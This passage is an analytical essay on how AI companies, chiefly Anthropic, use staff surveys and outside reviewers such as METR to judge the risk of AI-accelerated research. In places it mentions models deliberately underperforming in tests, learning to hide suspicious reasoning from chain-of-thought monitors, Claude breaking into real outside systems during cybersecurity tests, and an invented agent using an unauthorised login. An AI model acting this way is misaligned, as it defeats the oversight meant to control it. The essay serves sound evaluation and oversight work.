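The method is far from reliable. In 2009, the survey researchers Frederick Conrad and Johnny Blair reported that several judges who listened to the same test interviews agreed surprisingly little about where respondents had run into problems. Interviewers who probed beyond what respondents had said tended to see problems that most judges didn't. The judges agreed more about which questions most needed repair, which is usually what a company wants to know. In a later study, Blair and Conrad found that larger samples kept revealing serious problems that small ones had missed.

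Arithmetic explains part of that result. If a wording misleads 30% of people, five interviews have an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If it misleads 10%, the chance is 41% with five interviews and 65% with ten, and the tester still has to notice the misunderstanding. A few interviews are therefore good for finding gross faults, such as an ambiguous key word, but much worse for finding a reading that only one team shares. They also don't help when an engineer understands the question but would rather not answer it truthfully.

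### The many meanings of "four times as productive"

Testing should catch key terms like "productivity uplift". When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in spring 2026 without releasing it to the public, it asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI at all. In the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. (The geometric mean of 2× and 8× is 4×.) According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack, the workplace chat service.

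The figure mattered because Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. The rate of improvement on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts put the break in the trend. Anthropic had to judge whether AI was now doubling the speed of AI progress, a level it treats as dangerous. It concluded that AI was not, partly because staff who work faster still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that uplift would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress.

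*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes several things that a respondent could mean by "4×". These can differ widely. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on meetings, planning and checking, where AI doesn't help. In the other ten she uses AI to rewrite several hundred old tests, which would have taken her 130 hours by hand. Without AI she would have left most of those tests alone.

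| What the respondent compares | Redwood's term | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The time the same week's work would take without AI (160 hours against 40) | Current work acceleration | 4× |
| How much faster she would have to work, without AI, to be as useful to the company | Serial labour acceleration | 1.5× |
| How many people like her, without AI, would be as useful | Parallel labour acceleration | 2× |
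| The share of her code that AI wrote | Fraction of work done by AI | 90% |

The first and last rows are calculated from her week, while the middle two also depend on an assumption about how much the company values rewritten tests. The third figure is higher than the second because two people have to divide up the work and wait for each other, which makes them less useful than one person working at double speed. She could honestly give any of these answers to a question about "productivity uplift".

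The difference also affects the risk assessment. Redwood Research uses a simplified model in which a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up, and the rest comes from better algorithms, which need both labour and computing power:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 + ⅓

If staff really worked four times as fast at everything, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If they worked 1.55 times as fast, Redwood's own rough guess for Anthropic at the time, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponent relating the two speedups is uncertain, and Redwood finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a true fourfold staff speedup would more than double the speed of progress.

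Redwood's model reaches a doubling at about 5.3×, while Anthropic's estimate implies about 40×. The two organisations may disagree about how research works, or Anthropic's staff may have been reporting something much weaker than serial labour acceleration. In the second case, Anthropic's calm conclusion could be right and its headline number misleading. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which explanation was correct, because the company hadn't published the survey question or how long people spent on it. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish both, to say so if the survey had been low-effort, and to have its leaders state their own estimates under a precise definition.

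A precise definition doesn't solve every problem. METR defined value carefully in its survey of technical workers and asked about it in three ways. It asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and also what fraction of the value people would have produced without it. METR intended the answers to be reciprocals, so that someone who said two months would also say one half, but they were noticeably inconsistent. About two-thirds of respondents also triggered at least one of METR's checks for poor data, most often because their breakdown of working time added up to an impossible total. METR removed only the worst 10 of 359 responses. Many people complained that the survey was tiring, which is a real drawback of asking the same thing three times.

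METR also suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI and imagine doing them all by hand, as in the first row of the table. A few test interviews at Anthropic could check this in an afternoon.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

The best-documented staff survey in an AI risk assessment concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The company wanted to know whether the model had crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches when it can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. Such a model might speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep pace.

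The automated tests could no longer settle the matter. On one, which involved making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well over the 300-fold that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the system card.

The survey asked whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with instructions, memory and access to other programs). At first, the 16 answered as follows:

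- 11 said this was unlikely.
- 3 said it was likely with such improvements.
- 2 said the model could already do it.

Several of the five who did not say "unlikely" had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported very little uplift of their own. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gave the final result as 0 of 16.

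Anthropic openly called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the kind of document its policy would require if the model had crossed the threshold. The system card set out the five original answers. But when Anthropic summarised the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote only that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold as defined, and left out that nearly a third of them had first answered differently. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low.

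METR, the non-profit that ran the trial of developers' productivity, reviewed that part of the Risk Report and saw material that Anthropic had not published. In May 2026 it released its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and several of its objections concern how Anthropic questioned its staff.

The most consequential problem is with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had believed 45%, which would have been alarming, the result would still have been 0 of 16. A company can't conclude "very low risk" from answers that only show that respondents thought something was less likely than not.

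METR also doubted that the staff's estimates were well calibrated. Its own trial had shown that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work, and this survey question was harder because staff had to predict what a model might do after three months of improvements that nobody had made yet. Some of the people Anthropic surveyed had also hardly used the model, which was new.

The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a higher level of risk and the safeguards that go with it. The survey opened by telling staff that their answers were among the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an engineer who thought the model was nearly good enough would learn from the heading that her employer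 expected otherwise. METR considered these effects minor but plausible.

The follow-up conversations raise a similar worry. The five respondents were not anonymous, and a colleague involved in the risk assessment was asking whether they had really meant an answer that implied high risk. These conditions are close to those in which Blair and colleagues expect biased answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of what they said.

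Finally, one of the five never directly answered the threshold question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one had not directly answered.

### Following up on only one side

Anthropic had good reason to talk to the five, because their answers conflicted with each other and a cognitive tester would also use a conversation to find out what had gone wrong. The flaw was in following up with only those five. An engineer can also misread the question and wrongly answer "unlikely", and nobody checked the other 11 for this.

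Suppose a company asks 100 staff whether a model meets the threshold. 20 believe it does and 80 don't, but one in ten in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is 18 + 8 = 26 yeses. If the company follows up only with those 26, it removes the 8 mistaken yeses but misses the 2 mistaken noes, so it ends up with 18 yeses instead of the 20 it would get by talking to everyone. The error is modest when few people make mistakes, but it always makes the risk look lower, and it grows if even a few of the 18 soften their views during the conversation.

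The assessment of Mythos Preview shows the same pattern. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff said that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only the positive claims gave it a biased sample. Someone who had underrated the model's part in a discovery would have had no reason to come forward.

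A company with 16 respondents can follow up with all of them in four hours, at 15 minutes each. A larger company can follow up with people chosen at random from each answer group. Both should publish the first answers next to the revised ones, as the system card did but the Risk Report did not.

### What 0 of 16 can establish

Assume that none of these problems existed. The 16 are a random sample of comparable staff, they all understand the question, and they all answer candidly. If a share *p* of all such staff would say that the model meets the threshold, the chance that none of them turns up among the 16 is (1 − *p*)^16. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves reasonably open:

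p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So about 17% of comparable staff could disagree with the unanimous sixteen, and a sample this small would still miss all of them one time in twenty. The same calculation shows how much depends on the handling of a few answers:

| Result | Share who could still say "yes" (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16, as published | 17% |
| 0 of 15, leaving out the person who never answered | 18% |
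| 1 of 16, counting that person as a "yes" | 26% |
| 5 of 16, counting all the first answers other than "unlikely" | 55% |

Anthropic would need about 300 people to agree unanimously to bring the bound down to 1%. The 16 people surveyed were also not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger than any row shows.

Even 300 identical answers would establish only what staff believe. The bound doesn't account for the chance that they are all wrong, and colleagues who use the same tools and read the same chat channels can easily make the same mistake. A survey can give the company many people's experience of a model, but it can't justify a claim of very low risk by itself.

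METR reached much the same view. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also objected to the argument as a whole, because ruling out full automation of AI research doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if humans still chose the overall direction.

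For future surveys, METR recommended offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and what access they had. It suggested adding measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April and one that took account of two changes it expected Anthropic to make. The first change was to state that one respondent had never directly answered the question. The second was to restore the word "modest", which the survey had used before "scaffolding" but the Risk Report had left out. The omission made the result sound stronger, because staff had not ruled out what a *large* effort to improve the tools might achieve.

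### Who should answer

Anthropic had put versions of the threshold question to staff before Opus 4.6 and did so again afterwards:

| Model | Respondents | Said it could replace an entry-level researcher | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers | 0 | 15% to about 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 0, though 2 said "near-complete" | Median 100%, mean 220% |
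| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 from a wider mix of roles | 5 at first (now or within three months), 0 as published | Median 100%, mean 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 already, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | About 4× (separate poll) |

The Sonnet 4.5 result, 0 of 7, is the weakest of these because 35% of comparable staff could have disagreed. The result may still have been right. One of the seven reported that his productivity had roughly doubled, but the other estimates were between 15% and 40%, far from enough to replace anyone.

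For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited survey respondents mainly from the 30 staff who used Claude Code, its coding tool, the most. The respondents spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, and kept notes and transcripts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed a wider range of staff, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. A survey of them could therefore exaggerate what AI can do across the company. But someone who rarely uses a model can't have an informed view of it. The average reported uplift fell from 220% to 152% between the two surveys even though the later model was better, which suggests that the choice of respondents affected the result more than the change of model did.

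Redwood Research would rather hear from people who have thought hard about what uplift means than from an unbiased sample. METR wants larger samples, and would give priority to managers. These preferences conflict only if the company publishes just one average. It could record how many hours each person has used the model and report results separately for experienced users, occasional users and managers. If only the experienced users think the threshold is close, separate results would show this and an average would hide it.

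Another good feature of the Opus 4.5 survey was that Anthropic had stated a rule for interpreting the result. It would count the survey as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity boost was below 3×. Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6. The original answers for that model would have met both conditions, at 5 of 16 participants and a median of 2×, so Anthropic could have published them unrevised, reached the same decision and avoided most of METR's criticism of the follow-up. "Fewer than half" may not be a sensible bar, though, because a minority could be right about their own fields.

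With Mythos Preview, Anthropic did publish the answers unrevised. It said it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the previous time, but it hadn't held one. This is more transparent, but if Anthropic expected people to misread the question, it could have reworded it. The survey also carried less weight than before. Anthropic said it had concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly from everyday experience of using it, which the company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged by talking to employees and observing their work. It conceded that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to others. The decision therefore relied mainly on one person's impression of what many staff knew, much as the executive in the invented example received the engineer's warning through a monthly summary.

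### Checking answers against usage logs

Anthropic's largest published staff study had a different purpose, which was to examine how AI was changing work at the company. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%.

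The logs could confirm some of this. The mix of coding tasks that people reported roughly matched the mix in the transcripts. Over six months, the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Anthropic also pointed to a 67% rise in the number of code changes each engineer completed per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But logs can't show what the same people would have done without AI. Staff estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, so a count of completed changes includes many that nobody would have missed.

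Anthropic listed the study's limitations. Half the responses came from people who had volunteered after seeing posts on Slack, and only 31% of the 207 people who were sent direct messages replied, so staff with strong opinions were probably overrepresented. Respondents also had to remember how productive they had been a year earlier, which is difficult. Because the survey was not anonymous, Anthropic thought employees might have exaggerated the benefits of their company's product.

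Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name in its first item, and for their team and start date in later ones. The question about productivity has eight options: one for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done. Many people take the middle of a list as the normal answer, and the middle of this one is a gain of 20% to 60%. The average answer was 50%, which may be a coincidence. A version with equal numbers of options for gains and losses would help to show whether the list influenced the answers.

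In another item, people estimated what percentage of their work they could "fully delegate" to Claude, and more than half chose 0–20%. As Anthropic noted, some may have counted only tasks that needed no checking, while others may have included tasks that needed a light check. The answer ranges also overlap, so someone whose estimate is exactly 20% could tick either of two boxes. Cognitive testing would probably have caught both problems.

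The interviews were arguably more useful than the percentages for finding out about risks. One security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented but inexperienced colleague might suggest. Others worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. The questionnaire had no items on either concern, so Anthropic might not have heard about them without the interviews.

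### From February to August 2026

By the time of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report by ai.rud.is, says the rating for automated research was "low", but held with noticeably less conviction because the best task-based tests had stopped being informative. In February the overall rating had been "very low".

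Staff evidence could support or undermine the claim "not yet twice as fast", but only if the staff and the risk assessors mean the same thing by it. The invented engineer could say, without contradicting herself, that AI made her week's work four times as fast and that her company's research was nowhere near twice as fast. The share of code that Claude writes is no substitute, because it corresponds to the last row of the table of her week.

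Comparing companies is harder still. Until their surveys use the same wording, a "2×" from OpenAI and a "4×" from Anthropic could describe the same productivity gain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in a common assessment of a different subject, the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that develop them, in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR and Redwood Research have both suggested a common assessment of productivity, and METR has proposed repeating a survey like its own inside the major AI companies.

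### A better threshold question

The Opus 4.6 question combined at least five uncertainties: what counts as a replacement, in whose field, after how much improvement, by when, and with what probability. A redrafted version should separate them and begin with real tasks, so that respondents can recall specific work before making a judgment. The company can also partly check the answers by giving the model some of these tasks and seeing which respondents were right, much as Cooke's seed questions test a panel.

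The new version should leave out what the company expects or hopes to find. It should accept any percentage, including fractions of one, and count "I can't judge" separately. About ten people who won't take part in the survey should test the draft first, including some who rarely use the model. The company should decide before anyone answers how it will interpret the results and whom it will follow up with. It might then send its staff something like this:

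> We are assessing what this model can do. High and low estimates are equally useful.
>
> 1. In the past two weeks, roughly how many hours have you used the model, and for what kinds of work?
>
> 2. List three pieces of work, each lasting at least a week, that an entry-level researcher on your team has done in the past six months. For each, could the model have done it to the same standard, with the tools it has today and no more supervision than that person had? (Yes / No / I can't judge)
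>
> 3. Suppose two engineers spend the next three months improving the model's tools and instructions, without retraining the model. What is the probability that it could then do *all* the work of an entry-level researcher on your team, to the same standard and with no more supervision? Write any number from 0% to 100%, such as 0.2%, or "I can't judge".
>
> 4. What is the probability that it could do at least half of that work?
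>
> 5. What have you seen the model do, or fail to do, that most affected your answers?

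## Outside reviewers who question a company's staff

Even with a good survey form, an AI company still chooses whom to ask, follows up on unusual answers and writes the summary. In the invented case, the engineer's warning reached the executive as "one access configuration issue, closed". An outside reviewer can question the engineer directly instead of relying on summaries, but only if the company allows it. The company also decides what the reviewer may see, and often what the reviewer may publish.

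METR, which criticised Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, has questioned AI companies under several arrangements. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first attempt at a new kind of risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR questioned the company for two months, and its findings appeared alongside the report as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

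For its Frontier Risk Report of 2026, METR collected information from four companies about the AI agents they use internally. That October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. METR staff also spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November.

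| Engagement | Who answered, and how | What METR could check | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 review of the pilot report | Anthropic, in writing and on calls; one employee, in a structured interview | Written answers against drafts, internal documents and the interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by supplying internal information | The models themselves, which METR could test | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
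| October 2026 review | Nobody; METR read Anthropic's internal report | Whether the report's evidence supported its argument | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| November 2026 assessment | Anthropic staff, in about fifteen interviews | Interviews against internal data, and both against Anthropic's own report | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

### Written assurances

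Early in the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten statements it wanted to rely on, and asked whether the company could confirm each one and why. One statement was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its dangerous abilities. Another was that the model had never deliberately underperformed in tests, even in early versions.

Suppose a reviewer asks the manager at the AI company in the invented case, "Have you seen the agent do anything worrying with permissions?" He can answer "nothing significant" and believe it, because he gets to decide what counts as worrying. Suppose the reviewer instead asks him to confirm the statement "Since 1 March, the agent has not used a login that nobody gave it, in testing or in service." If he confirms it, he has put a plainly false statement on record, and the log of the engineer's test run contradicts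 it. If he declines, the reviewer knows what to investigate. If he confirms it "except for one configuration issue, now closed", the reviewer can ask what the issue was. A careful manager would check with the engineers before responding, and might learn something he didn't know.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. An engineer who sees her employer confirm something false can object, but she would find it hard to object to a vague answer like "nothing significant".

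Several of the checklist's ten statements concern what the company *knows*, so a company that never looked for problems could honestly confirm them. For the statement about playing dumb, METR addressed this by also asking Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have caught the behaviour. A checklist can also miss things its writer didn't think of. METR included a catch-all statement that Anthropic was withholding nothing researchers would consider essential, but this leaves the company to judge what is essential.

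In 2025, Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR questioned one of its answers about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. In its checklist response, Anthropic had indicated that it put a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

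METR doesn't accuse anyone of hiding anything, and the most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the first answer believed it. Large companies train models in many stages, and the person who fills in the form may not know what every team did. The correction still mattered because one of METR's main remaining disagreements with the report was that the model might pursue bad goals without writing about them. METR thought this more plausible if training had discouraged the model from writing about such goals. "Negligible" was also the kind of word that a specific assurance is supposed to exclude, because it expresses a judgement about an amount without giving the amount.

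METR has continued to ask follow-up questions in writing. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from 2026, draws on Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions from a previous review. The public has seen less than METR has. When METR used a similar checklist with OpenAI for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, the redactions included the checklist's specific wording, Lucas Sato of METR said in an online discussion. In the Anthropic review, METR could publish all ten statements but none of the answers, so readers don't know which statements Anthropic confirmed.

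### What interviews add

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. People who have read the official version may simply repeat it, and the reviewer who questioned the invented engineer kept her log closed for a similar reason. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the checklist.

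One employee can't vouch for ten statements about different parts of a model's training. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one person at random would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing fifteen would have a 79% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, and someone with an awkward fact to report may not respond to a call her employer posted. A written question led to the change in the answer about training pressure.

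The November 2026 assessment relied much more on conversation. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

The reviewers heard some things that would not have shown up in the data. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. Researchers form hunches like this by watching many small attempts nearly succeed, so they can warn of a change before it appears in benchmark scores.

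An interviewer can also find out how unsure people are. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Several people have usually had to agree on one interpretation before a company sends a written reply, so a reviewer who only reads replies may never hear about the others.

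Interviews help less when staff are unwilling to speak openly. The people METR interviews work for the company under review and may own shares in it, and the interviewer knows who they are. Some people will talk to an outsider only if nobody can identify them, so they need a separate, anonymous channel.

### What documents add

METR did not question anyone for its October 2026 review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" but still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

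A reviewer who has only a document sees only what its writers included. If the 2025 review had worked this way, METR could not have asked about the "negligible" training pressure.

Original records are harder for a company to slant than a report, and the company may discover problems it had missed while gathering them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while assembling records to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

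That incident came to light without a question from METR. Anthropic had to put together a complete set of records for somebody else, which exposed a gap in its own search. A reviewer of the invented company might get a similar result by asking for the logs of every test run since March, rather than just the runs in which something went wrong. The company would then have to include the engineer's run, even though nobody had classified it as an incident.

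Companies don't always give reviewers the records. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power it had put into its newer model, adjusted for better algorithms, but METR could not directly verify them. In 2026 METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

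### Who decides what the public may read

All four arrangements gave companies some control over what was published. In 2025 Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that it would look only for leaks of confidential information. In October 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. It let the conclusions stand and redacted nothing, but this is weak reassurance about vetoes in general, because readers see only the reviews that companies chose not to block.

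The Frontier Risk Report had a similar problem. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information, and nobody would announce that it had taken part. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

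The companies' option to leave may also have affected how METR treated those that stayed. METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were redacted without a note.

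METR says that it stands by its conclusions, and a careful writer would cut some indefensible claims anyway. Still, an outside reviewer brought in to avoid one source of bias can introduce another. METR has to be able to come back next year, much as the engineer who wrote 5 when her true answer was 7 had to go on working with her colleagues.

The November assessment had the most open disclosure rules but also the largest gaps. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

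One of those gaps concerns a conclusion that many readers cared about. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as one of METR's central findings that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw the details about bottlenecks but could not describe them.

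On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Giving METR more access seems to have reduced the evidence available to the public. In 2025 Anthropic redacted little from its own report. METR could identify the only redactions that mattered to its assessment, and it agreed with them. A year later METR saw far more, much of it valuable to competitors, and could publish far less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic has a real interest in protecting such secrets, but it could let a second evaluator read the same evidence under the same promise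 of secrecy and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

### Two versions of the August 2026 report

In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator showed a speed-up of 1.97 times, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

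The public sentence was a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to a doubling, the level Anthropic treats as dangerous, and how easily the guess could be wrong. A reader wants to know whether the company is far below that level or might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

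METR's own figures fall on both sides of 2. Its best estimate was the doubling mentioned earlier, with about 80% of the increase due to AI, but according to Bot Mutiny it would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3 times. On the simplest reading of these numbers:

acceleration due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (total acceleration − 1)

| Total acceleration | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times |
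| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times |

The middle row supports "not yet by a factor of 2", but the bottom row, which the evidence could not rule out, does not. Anthropic could have written "probably just under 2, possibly over" without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor.

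Some of Gyges's objections concern personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

Other objections concern money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the research centre from which METR spun out, and it funded a RAND programme that later gave METR ten million dollars. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic, and he co-wrote, with three others, the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

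Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and too weak. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

METR says its highest priority is to make accurate and impartial assessments. It says that donations fund its work, and that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. It disclosed such a conflict in November. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

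Anthropic argues that because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, somebody outside has to read the rest and report on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, which partly answers the objection about staffing.

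METR called one Anthropic report far from adequate and drew attention to Anthropic's redactions in another, so its published work doesn't read like that of a captured reviewer. But in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also agreed that the risk was low. Without a known correct answer to check against, readers can't tell whether METR agreed because Anthropic was right or because the two organisations think alike. When a reviewer discloses a conflict of interest, readers have reason to discount its verdict, but they don't know by how much.

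The argument about power is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, METR could report this but could not insist on the check. METR also admits that it relies on good relationships with companies, which is in tension with Anthropic's requirement of operational independence. Embedded evaluators are a good way to gather information that would otherwise stay inside the company, but I don't think they are comparable to bank supervisors while companies can choose whether to grant access.

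*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the state of the science as well as about independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, which would be a problem even for a perfectly independent auditor. Assurance checklists help a little because they replace a company's general confidence with statements that could prove false.

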